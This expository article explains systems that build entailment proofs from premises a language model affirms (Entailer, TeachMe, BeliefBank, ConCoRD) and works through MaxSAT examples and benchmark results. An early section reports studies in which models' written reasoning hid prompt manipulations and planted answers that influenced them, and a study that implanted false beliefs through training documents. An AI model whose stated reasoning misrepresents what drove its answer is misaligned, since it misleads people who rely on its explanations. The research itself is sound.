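# Building proofs from what a language model itself believes

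## What counts as a model's belief, and what a proof built on it is meant to show

Some question-answering systems make a language model support its answers with proofs. The system prompts the model for premises that would establish an answer, checks in separate calls whether the model labels each premise true, and discards any proof with a premise the model labels false. Related systems gather many such true-or-false judgments into a network and change the ones that contradict the rest. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built several of these systems between 2021 and 2023 to produce answers that a person could inspect and to see what the model takes to be true.

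A magnet cannot attract an American penny, but a model asked whether it can might reply with a bare "yes", which gives a reader nothing to examine. The model might also write a free-form explanation, saying that the penny will stick because coins are metal and magnets pull on metal. Or the system around the model could return a proof. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) includes a dialogue in which its system, TeachMe, answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a magnet can attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The model had affirmed both premises when TeachMe put them to it one at a time. The answer is still wrong, but the proof includes the false premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal, which a reader can dispute.

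A free-form explanation would show a careful reader much the same mistake, but nothing ties it to the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the standard distinction between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model actually reached its output. Chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, can be plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which testers tampered with the prompt. When they arranged multiple-choice prompts to favour one position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned the arrangement. When they planted an answer in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25%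 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Models do sometimes use their written reasoning to reach an answer, though. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through its reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before a second model that saw only the text. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers and the second model improved at closer to the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out its answer as it wrote. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from the text alone.

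### Proofs in ordinary language

The proofs in these systems consist of entailment steps, each of which is a set of premises and the one conclusion that supposedly follows from them. When the conclusion of one step serves as a premise of the next, the steps form an entailment tree. The root of the tree is the hypothesis (the statement at issue, usually a candidate answer rewritten as a sentence).

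*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a system of the same name that builds proofs only from premises the model affirms. One example, also about magnets, is a small proof tree for the hypothesis that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle. Two premises support the hypothesis: a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic, and a magnet will stick to magnetic metals. The first premise has its own support, since metal is sometimes magnetic and a belt buckle is made of metal. Working from a hypothesis to premises that would establish it, and then to premises for those premises, is called backward chaining.

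Tafjord and colleagues point out that they use the word "proof" loosely, without the guarantees of formal logic. The lower step concludes that a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic because it is made of metal and metal is sometimes magnetic. The same argument sounds just as plausible for a penny, but neither conclusion follows logically, because the metals that are magnetic may not be the ones used in belt buckles or pennies.

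The format and the loose standard come from a dataset called EntailmentBank. To build it, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, trained three students to write trees for the correct answers to 1,840 grade-school science questions. A step was acceptable if its conclusion was what "a person would typically infer" from the premises. The students also tried to spell out everything a young child would need to know, which slowed the work to about 20 minutes a question and some 600 paid hours in all. The dataset has 5,881 steps, and the average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17.

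Most steps combine two sentences to produce a new one. Some replace a term with a narrower one, as when "reflective objects reflect light" and "a mirror is a reflective object" give "a mirror reflects light". In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a specific rule to a case. For example, species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor, so horses and rhinoceroses may share one.

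The premises at the bottom of these trees came largely from science facts that people had compiled. Later systems let the model generate the premises, and a model will generate premises for almost any claim. Tafjord and colleagues give the example of a model concluding that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the premise that animals have six legs is false. To catch such cases, the systems use self-querying, which means asking the model in a separate call whether a statement or inference it generated is correct.

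### When a model counts as believing something

Tafjord and colleagues say in a footnote that a model believes a statement if, under self-querying, it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They call such statements beliefs rather than knowledge because they may be false. This working definition can be used without deciding whether a language model has a mind or which theory of belief is right. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that language models might now count as believers under a wider range of theories than thermostats and chess computers did.

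In the philosophical tradition that these papers cite, to believe a statement is to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says this may involve assenting to the statement, being surprised if it turns out false, accepting what it implies, and relying on it in one's plans. Someone can hold a belief without voicing assent, like a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) names two expectations for a question-answering system. If the system believes that eagles are birds, it should also say yes to rewordings ("Is an eagle a type of bird?") and get the consequences right, such as that eagles lay eggs.

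*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests the richer notion of belief directly. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the higher figure when it wrote code for a smart oven, whether it allowed for hotter ovens when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether it defended the figure in a debate. Claims implanted this way often passed such tests. Models given a false claim only in their instructions also used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. But a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. A single yes-or-no question would have revealed only one of these attitudes.

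A model's actions can also contradict its statements in smaller ways. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three moments in a simple grid game when a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three fields, including kidney disease screening, and asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions were about how likely something was, and others called for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which Smolin and Wilder read as a degree of belief, predicted the replies well, and one stated probability accounted for more than 90% of that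 predictive power. In weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer guide. The decisions were also replies to prompts, so the result concerns consistency across kinds of answer more than conduct in the world. It also doesn't transfer easily to the systems of 2021 to 2023, most of which ran on versions of T5, a model with at most 11 billion parameters and far weaker than the ones that did best here.

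### Valid, faithful, truthful, true

Four questions about a proof are easy to confuse: whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the system chose its answer because of the proof, whether the model affirms the premises, and whether the premises are true. The papers call a proof truthful when the model affirms every part of it, an unfortunate term because the parts may still be false. TeachMe's penny proof is truthful in this sense. Its conclusion follows from its premises, and TeachMe gave the answer because that proof scored highest, but the proof includes the false claim that pennies are made of magnetic metal.

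A proof can also fail when all its premises are true. From the premises that cooking requires heating the food and that fire can heat things, Entailer concluded that cooking food requires someone to build a fire. The model affirmed both premises and the system used them to choose its answer, but the conclusion does not follow, because an electric stove can also heat food.

A model can also fail to affirm a true statement. Later in the penny dialogue, TeachMe outputs the false claim that a magnet can attract copper. A correct proof that a magnet cannot attract a copper pan needs the opposite premise, which the model would presumably have rejected at that point, so self-querying would have discarded a sound argument.

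The papers explain "faithful" in two ways. They briefly define it as the answer following from the reasoning, which is just validity again. But when they argue that their systems are faithful, their reason is that the system always picks the answer with the highest-scoring proof, so the proof is by construction the reason for the choice. The word is best kept for this second sense. Suppose a system immediately answers that a suit of armour conducts electricity, and adds afterwards that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The premises are true, the model affirms them and the conclusion follows, but the proof is not faithful because it played no part in the answer.

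Even a faithful proof explains only why the system as a whole chose its answer. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) state that they make no claim about how the language model inside their system reasons. A proof may show that the answer about the penny depended on the model saying yes to "a penny is made of magnetic metal", but it doesn't explain why the model said yes.

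One of the two hopes that the builders of these systems had for such proofs was that a person could check them. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reason that if a wrong answer follows from the system's beliefs, then either a belief is false or a step is invalid, and a user can find the fault and correct it. The user needs to know the relevant facts, such as that copper is not magnetic, but the model doesn't need to believe anything, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who produced it. The loose standard of inference can make the fault hard to locate. For example, seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so a person might typically infer that strawberries have their seeds inside, and it is hard to say which part of that proof a user should mark as wrong.

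The other hope was that proofs would reveal what the model believes, and Tafjord and colleagues describe them as a window into its beliefs. Proofs can do this only if the model's "yes" to a statement reflects what it believes, but a "yes" may be a guess or a lie.

### Settling contradictions by weight

A model may also give answers that cannot all be true. In one example from *Language Models with Rationality*, the model agreed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that together these statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it answered no when asked directly whether heating ice will leave a puddle. The model's belief about puddles is then unclear, and several systems use a calculation called weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) to decide it.

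The calculation treats every answer from the model as a constraint weighted by the model's confidence. Rules that connect the statements are also weighted constraints. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog, so labelling that statement false adds a penalty of 0.9. A rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8, so labelling "a poodle is a dog" true and "a poodle has a tail" false adds a penalty of 0.8. The task is to label every statement true or false so that the total penalty is as small as possible.

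The penny makes a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives these answers:

- A, "a penny is made of copper": true, confidence 0.9
- B, "a magnet attracts copper": true, confidence 0.6
- C, "a magnet attracts a penny": false, confidence 0.7

Under a rule of weight 0.8, if A and B are true, so is C. A solver represents this as "not A, or not B, or C", which is violated only when A and B are true and C is false. The model gave those answers, so keeping them all adds a penalty of 0.8. The alternative is to overturn one of them.

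| A | B | C | What breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | the rule | 0.8 |
| false | true | false | the answer on A | 0.9 |
| true | false | false | the answer on B | 0.6 |
| true | true | true | the answer on C | 0.7 |

The other four combinations overturn two or three answers and carry a penalty of at least 1.3. The labelling with the lowest penalty rejects the claim that a magnet attracts copper and keeps the other two answers, which happens to be the right repair. The number of combinations grows from eight for three statements to more than a billion for thirty, so real systems use specialised software to solve the problem.

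Small changes in the numbers can change the result. With a rule weight of 0.5, the solver incurs the smallest penalty by breaking the rule and leaving the contradiction in place. With the rule back at 0.8 and the confidence in B raised from 0.6 to 0.75, the solver reverses the label on C instead. The labels then satisfy the rule, but they imply that magnets attract both copper and pennies. Because the result depends on how confidences compare with rule weights, Kassner and colleagues multiplied the confidences by a scaling factor, which they tuned on data kept separate from their experiments.

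## BeliefBank and ConCoRD: checking separate answers against rules from outside the model

BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, asks a question-answering model about everyday animals and plants and stores each answer, with the model's confidence, in a memory outside the model. People supply the rules that the stored answers should satisfy. The system can override the model's answers but never changes the model.

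The model was Macaw, a version of T5 with 770 million parameters and extra training on about 400,000 questions and answers. Macaw answered yes too often. It did so for about 98% of the true statements in the test, but only about 54% of the statements it answered yes to were true. It classified a poodle as a dog, but also as a plant and as a bathroom. Rules such as "nothing is both a dog and a plant" can catch errors like these.

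Most of the rules came from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. The team picked 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and turned entries about them into rules, so that "dogs have tails" became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They removed false rules by hand, which left 1,836. Another 776 rules make pairs of categories mutually exclusive, assuming that neighbouring branches of a taxonomy, such as dogs and birds, never overlap. The team also added weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or some other animal with a tail". Without these, a system could satisfy every rule by labelling everything false.

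The test set has 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The team labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, and used the rules to work out the rest. This saved labour, but it makes the test lenient. The correct labels therefore agree with the rules, so a system that changes its answers to fit the rules will also tend to match the labels more often.

### Overturning answers

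The first of BeliefBank's two mechanisms is a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for the cheapest way to reconcile the model's answers with the rules. Suppose, with invented confidences, that the model gives four answers about swallows:

- "a swallow is a bird": yes, 0.7
- "a swallow is a fish": yes, 0.8
- "a swallow has wings": yes, 0.9
- "a swallow has gills": no, 0.6

Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.8: birds have wings, fish have gills, a bird is not a fish, and a fish is not a bird. The last two are equivalent, but BeliefBank lists both, so labeling a swallow as both a bird and a fish incurs the penalty twice. The example leaves out the weaker backward rules.

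| Change to the answers | Overturned answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| it has gills | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| it is not a bird | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| it is not a bird and has gills | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| it is not a fish | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every other combination has a total penalty above 0.8, so the solver labels "a swallow is a fish" false. The model assigned higher confidence to "fish" than to "bird", but "fish" also conflicts with the answer about gills.

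Suppose the model had answered yes to gills, with the same confidence of 0.6. Giving up "bird" would carry a penalty of 0.7 and break no rules, while giving up "fish" would still carry a penalty of 0.8, so the solver would conclude that a swallow is a fish with gills and wings. All four rules are correct, but the wrong answers about fish and gills support each other and together outweigh the right answer that a swallow is a bird.

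The solver fixed some of Macaw's answers but made others wrong. Macaw affirmed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which broke a rule. The solver correctly gave up "vertebrate", because Macaw also believed that a pine is a tree, and denying "plant" would have broken more rules. In another case, Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also affirmed that rats catch mice and have tails. Under several rules, these traits were weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Together those rules outweighed a strong rule against it, so the solver wrongly changed the answer to yes.

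### Reminding the model

The second mechanism, feedback, is meant to get better answers from the model in the first place. For each new question about an animal or plant, BeliefBank adds three stored beliefs about it to the prompt. Macaw answered yes when asked directly whether swallows have gills, but no when the prompt began with "Swallows are not fish."

The system uses the rules to choose the three stored beliefs that would clash most with a yes or a no. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a no would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates.

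Kassner and colleagues asked the questions in ten batches and scored the stored beliefs at the end. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true statements the system affirms with the share of its affirmations that are true. They didn't use the percentage of correct answers because most of the statements are false, so a system that said no to everything would have scored well. They measured consistency as the percentage of rules that hold, counting only rules whose "if" part the system believes.

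| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the solver, and feedback added less than a point of accuracy. Even that small gain is surprising, since the feedback reminded the model of its own answers. Kassner and colleagues speculate that a reminder focuses the model on relevant facts or clarifies which sense of a word is meant (for example, "a swallow has wings" shows that "swallow" means the bird). Reminders about other animals and plants made almost no difference.

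Feedback can also spread a mistake. Macaw wrongly denied that a poodle is a mammal, and including that answer in a later prompt led it to deny that a poodle is a dog, a question it had answered correctly without feedback.

### Letting a classifier find the rules

BeliefBank relies on rules that someone has already collected. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced these rules with a second model's predictions in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each question and answer into a statement. It then passes pairs of statements to the second model, an entailment classifier trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

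ConCoRD then looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = product over kept answers of [p / (1 − p)]^β × product over broken relations of (1 − q)^(1 − β)

Here p is the question-answering model's confidence in an answer, and q is the classifier's confidence in a relation. Each answer that the system keeps multiplies the score by that answer's odds, while an overturned answer doesn't change the score. The setting β controls the relative weight of answers and relations, from only relations at 0 to only answers at 1. ConCoRD ignores relations below a minimum confidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a MaxSAT solver can handle.

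In one of the paper's examples, Macaw's answers are that a sparrow is a bird, that birds have feet, and that a sparrow does not have feet. Suppose Macaw's confidence is 0.9 in "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.6 in "a sparrow does not have feet", and the classifier's confidence is 0.9 that being a bird implies having feet. With β at 0.5, the exponents are equal and can be left out without affecting the ranking. Keeping both answers scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35. Changing only the first to "a sparrow is not a bird" scores 1.5, and changing only the second to "a sparrow has feet" scores 9, so ConCoRD makes the second change.

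The classifier compares only two statements at a time. "A sparrow is a bird" implies "a sparrow has feet" only if birds have feet, so that premise has to come from the classifier, which may be wrong.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. For a larger Macaw with three billion parameters, F1 rose from 85.5 to 93.1 and consistency from 87.1 to 94.7. These scores are not comparable with those in the original BeliefBank paper, which has a much lower starting F1 for the smaller model and different counts of facts and rules. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with BeliefBank's own rules, F1 reached only 86.2 for the smaller model and 90.5 for the larger one. They suggest that detecting relations and filtering out doubtful ones works better than rigidly applying a fixed list.

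The gains were smaller on harder material. For groups of related questions about a picture, such as what colour a horse is and whether it is brown, ConCoRD chose between a model's top two answers. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. Mitchell and colleagues also tried it on factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, and gave the solver a relevant sentence from a reference text to treat as true. F1, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 33.2 to 35.1 for the largest model.

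Mitchell and colleagues also counted how many changes helped. On BeliefBank, ConCoRD corrected 723 of the larger Macaw's answers and made 277 correct ones wrong. It found similar results on the questions about pictures (576 and 238) and the search questions (168 and 69), so a little over a quarter of the changes did harm in each case. The answers improve as a set, but an overturned answer is weak evidence that the model was wrong about that statement.

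### Training on the rules

Both systems leave the model as it was, so it goes on making the same mistakes and the solver has to run every time. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used the rules to train the model instead. Their method minimises a "semantic loss", a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to combinations of answers that satisfy a rule:

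loss = −log P(the rule holds)

One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Let p be the model's probability for "a daffodil is a flower" and q its probability for "a daffodil is mortal". The rule fails only if a daffodil is a flower and not mortal, so it holds with probability 1 − p(1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, this probability is 0.37 and the loss is 0.99 (using natural logarithms). Raising q to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.20, but lowering p to 0.1 instead cuts it to 0.07, so training could also satisfy the rule by teaching the model that a daffodil is not a flower.

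To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add known facts to the rule. If a daffodil is known to be a flower, the only acceptable combination is that it is a flower and mortal, and the loss becomes −log(pq). This equals −log p − log q, the ordinary loss for training a model to say yes to both statements. In this common case, the rule contributes an extra correct answer to train on that nobody had to label.

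Calanzone and colleagues trained the smaller Macaw on facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested it on BeliefBank's 85 other animals and plants. F1 rose from 81 to 96 and consistency from 83 to 99. ConCoRD scored 91 on both measures. What the model learned about an albatross carried over to birds it had not trained on, which the researchers attribute to the close resemblance between the training and test entities.

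The advantage over ordinary training is smaller than it first looks. Macaw trained on the same starting facts without the rules scored an F1 of 3, because about 90% of the facts were false and it learned to answer no to nearly everything. It had also seen none of the consequences that the rules supplied. Rules helped most when labelled facts were scarce. When both methods could draw on a random 5% of all the training facts, including consequences, training with rules led by 81 to 72. At 10%, ordinary training was slightly ahead on F1, by 91 to 89, but still behind on consistency.

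Training on one kind of rule can also damage another kind of consistency. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, only on implications like the one about daffodils. Its F1 on BeliefBank reached 98, but it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time. If it agreed that an albatross is a bird, it almost always agreed that an albatross is not a bird. A version trained on both negation and implication gave opposite answers 82% of the time, up from 34% before training, and its F1 rose from 27 to 75. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 52 to 62, so the training seems to have made the model somewhat less fluent.

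The same problem undermines the most striking evidence of transfer. Without further training, the implication-only model satisfied about 98% of the entailment steps in EntailmentBank's science proofs. But it answered yes to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements when the options were yes and no. A step counts as broken only if the model affirms the premises and denies the conclusion, which a model that affirms nearly everything will rarely do. The version trained on both kinds of rule satisfied about 69% of steps, doing better than the original Llama 2 on the deeper trees but worse on the shallow ones.

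A test on ConceptNet gives better evidence that the training generalizes. The researchers trained Llama 2 on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, then asked about properties that 432 narrower categories should inherit. F1 rose from 21 to 72, but one measure of consistency, which tests the implications in contrapositive form (if not B, then not A), fell from 84 to 59.

### Newer models and the limits of outside rules

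Such checks are still useful for better models. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, rewrote 350 questions in logically equivalent ways, for instance with a double negative. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. More reasoning effort raised this to 85.4%, and o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, reached 96.9%. These rules require no knowledge of animals or any other subject, so they are easy to supply, but they can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

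Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. They measured how often a model's next-word probabilities satisfied a rule better than chance. No model did so on more than about 23% of examples for the rule that a word should fit either a statement or its negation but not both. On simple implications, such as that a golden retriever is a mammal if it is a dog, larger models often did worse. Google's Gemma 3 fell from 80% at its smallest size to 45% at its largest. "Dog" and "mammal" compete to be the next word. Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities to allow for this, but larger models may still have scored lower because they give the more specific word a higher probability, rather than because they reason less well.

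Richardson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that rules could replace ordinary training. An implication excludes only one of the four combinations of true and false, so a model learns little from being told that it holds, whereas a sentence of real text specifies every word. They suggest that rules may be more useful for finding which examples a model should learn from, but they trained no models to test this.

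The main advantage of outside rules is that they don't depend on the model's own mistakes. If a model treats all metals as magnetic, its answers that a penny is metal and that a magnet will attract it are consistent. An outside rule that copper is not magnetic would expose the error if the model also answered that pennies are made of copper. ConCoRD is less independent, because its classifier is another language model that was trained on similar text and may have the same misconceptions.

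Outside rules can be wrong too. Calanzone and colleagues hope that a model trained on the rule that an albatross can fly because it is a bird will infer that a cockerel can fly. Cockerels can barely fly, and BeliefBank's test set also includes penguins, which can't fly at all. With a solver, a confident answer can override a bad rule, but training builds the rule into the model. Having a language model write the rules would save labour, but those rules could also be wrong. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested model-written rules on puzzles such as sudoku and found that training with one faulty rule lowered consistency by 23 points.

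The larger limitation is coverage. Kassner and colleagues describe a real exchange in which a model said that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue. It then named oxygen as the gas that plants produce and said that this gas is green. None of BeliefBank's rules about animals and plants would have caught these contradictions. Even a perfect set of rules needs several related answers to compare. The test sets provide these by design, but someone who asks a single question gives the system nothing to check the answer against, unless the system generates related statements itself.

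## Entailer: proofs that use only premises the model affirms

Entailer generates related statements itself, so it can start from a single question. It builds a proof for each possible answer, looks for further support where a premise is doubtful, and returns the answer whose proof is best.

First, Entailer turns each answer into a hypothesis. The question "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow?" becomes "the sky is blue" and "the sky is yellow". If a question has no options, Macaw, the model that BeliefBank used, supplies candidate answers.

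Tafjord and colleagues trained one model, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, to do three things:

- Given a hypothesis, it writes premises. For "a paperclip is made of metal", it might write "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal".
- Given a single statement, it scores whether the statement is true. "A paperclip is made of steel" scores 0.995.
- Given some premises and a hypothesis, it scores whether the hypothesis follows, regardless of whether the premises are true. The inference about the paperclip scores 0.998.

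The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the probability that the model gives to the word "true" or "false". The score for a single statement is called its direct score, and the researchers count the statement as a belief if that score is above 0.5. The score for an inference is called its entailment score.

### Growing a proof

Because the model will write premises for almost anything, Entailer generates more than it needs and filters them. In the most thorough version, it samples six sets of premises for each answer. It discards any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5, then ranks the others:

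proof score = (product of the premise scores) × (entailment score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "a suit of armour conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.60. It gives higher scores to the premises "a suit of armour is made of metal" (0.98) and "metals conduct electricity" (0.97), and it scores the inference from them at 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. This is higher than the direct score, so Entailer keeps the proof.

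A proof helps less when the model already gives a claim a high score. Suppose that "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system" has a direct score of 0.99. The model might generate a proof from the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass (0.97) and that Jupiter has the greatest mass (0.98), with an entailment score of 0.97. The proof score is 0.92, which is lower than the direct score. If the claim is a premise in a larger proof, Entailer drops this proof and leaves the claim unsupported. If the claim is itself the answer, Entailer keeps the proof and gives the answer a score of 0.92, because every answer must have at least one step of proof.

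Entailer then repeats the process for each premise, using this rule:

node score = the larger of the direct score and the proof score

A node is any statement in the tree. A node's proof score is the product of its premises' node scores and the score of the inference, so a better proof of one premise raises the proof scores of the nodes above it. For example, the earlier proof that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle would score 0.66 if the model gave 0.70 to "a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic", 0.98 to "a magnet will stick to magnetic metals" and 0.96 to the inference. Entailer would then try to support the weak premise with "metal is sometimes magnetic" (0.97) and "a belt buckle is made of metal" (0.98). With an inference score of 0.95, that smaller proof would score 0.90. Replacing 0.70 with 0.90 would raise the score of the whole proof to 0.85.

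The search ends when no proof improves on a direct score, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth (three levels in the longest runs). Entailer stops at statements the model is already confident about, whereas earlier systems of this kind stopped at facts that someone had supplied.

Entailer filters premises before it looks for deeper proofs, so it discards a premise with a direct score of 0.45 even if the model could have proved it from statements it rates as almost certainly true. Entailer doesn't filter answers this way, so it can return an answer that the model would rate as false if asked directly, as long as the proof scores well.

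### What the numbers mean

Multiplying the scores makes sense if the premises are independent. If two premises tend to be true or false together, the product counts the same doubt twice. The related system in *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) uses the lowest score in the proof instead. A more elaborate method, from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), repeatedly samples the premises, including each according to its probability, and measures how often the conclusion follows. A conclusion that doesn't need every premise loses less of its score this way.

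Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, object that Entailer and similar systems treat a model's scores as calibrated, as if 90% of statements with a score of 0.9 were true. On one dataset, nearly a third of the false statements scored at least 0.9. When Kassner and colleagues later used Entailer's model in their own system, they found that its raw scores tended to bunch near 0 and 1, so they rescaled them. Tiny differences between bunched scores can decide which answer wins. Choosing the best of six proofs adds to the problem, because a wrong answer can win with just one proof that the model overrates.

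The scores also depend heavily on human judgment. Tafjord and colleagues took 1,313 questions from EntailmentBank and split their entailment trees into 4,175 single steps with about 9,000 true premises. These were all examples of good reasoning. To get bad examples, the researchers trained an early version of the model on the good steps and had it write proofs for the three wrong answers to each question. Each of the 3,939 resulting proofs should contain a mistake somewhere.

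Crowdworkers checked 3,673 of these proofs for mistakes. They marked whether each premise was "generally true", and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. Three people judged each proof, and three more judged it when the first three had no majority. Dropping the cases that remained undecided left labels for 7,013 premises and 3,391 inferences.

The model thus learned to label statements "true" or "false" as people had, so its direct score is partly a prediction of what a crowdworker would say. Most of the knowledge behind that prediction must still come from T5's original training, since some 16,000 statements can't cover everything the test questions ask about. The extra training helps a user who only wants true premises, but it weakens the claim that Entailer's proofs reveal what the model believes. A high score for "metals conduct electricity" shows that the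 model can recognise the sort of statement people call true, but not that it relies on the statement elsewhere.

Entailer's inferences have many human labels, but the labels are not very reliable. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found that the people who judged the inferences agreed 70% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They attribute this to the instructions, which gave little guidance on what makes an inference good enough. They wrote a rubric with more than 30 conditions, and when four of them applied it to new examples, they agreed 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.53.

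### Accuracy with and without proofs

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA, which mixes science facts with everyday knowledge, and 557 from QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another. They didn't train the model on either dataset. Entailer got 75.2% right on OpenBookQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz when it chose the answer with the best proof, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when it chose the answer with the highest direct score. The proofs didn't significantly improve accuracy, but the researchers' aim was to add them without reducing it.

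The two methods often chose different answers. On OpenBookQA, the direct score got 51 questions right that the proofs got wrong. Both methods got the same total right, so the proofs must have corrected about 51 others. The proofs changed the answer on roughly a fifth of the questions, which is good evidence that they do more than justify a choice the model had already made.

The researchers also tried relying on whichever had the higher confidence, the proof or the direct score, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. On 16.8% of the OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions, the chosen answer was no longer the one with the best proof, so the proof didn't explain the choice.

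Deeper proofs made no significant difference to accuracy either, although 338 of the 500 proofs on OpenBookQA had more than one level. Allowing up to three levels instead of one also raised the time for a four-option question from about 80 seconds to about 360 seconds on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

Weir, Clark and Van Durme re-implemented the algorithm and ran it on questions from EntailmentBank. With Entailer's own model, accuracy was 71.1% for one-level proofs and 73.2% for proofs of up to three levels. With a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 48.7% when they allowed the deeper proofs. A weaker model presumably makes more mistakes when it writes and scores premises, and a deeper search gives it more chances to make them.

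Entailer was not especially accurate even for its time. By 2022, a Google model with 540 billion parameters had reached 91.0% on OpenBookQA with worked examples in its prompt.

### What people thought of the proofs

Six people from the Allen Institute compared Entailer's one-level proofs with Macaw's explanations for the correct answers to 100 OpenBookQA questions, without knowing which system had written which. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%.

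One question was which animal's habitat is likely to contain peat. Macaw's explanation for the answer "alligator" was that swamps contain peat and that a swamp is a kind of environment, which doesn't mention alligators. Entailer's premises were that alligators live in swampy environments and that peat is likely to occur in such places.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from self-querying. Entailer's model was also trained to write entailment steps, which could explain much of the gap. A more direct test would have been to turn off the checks and leave everything else the same. Tafjord and colleagues decided against it because they reasoned that unchecked proofs would necessarily be worse, since the checks remove false premises and bad inferences. They say a sample confirmed this but give no figures. But the checks remove what the model judges to be false or invalid,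 so how much they help depends on how accurate its judgments are.

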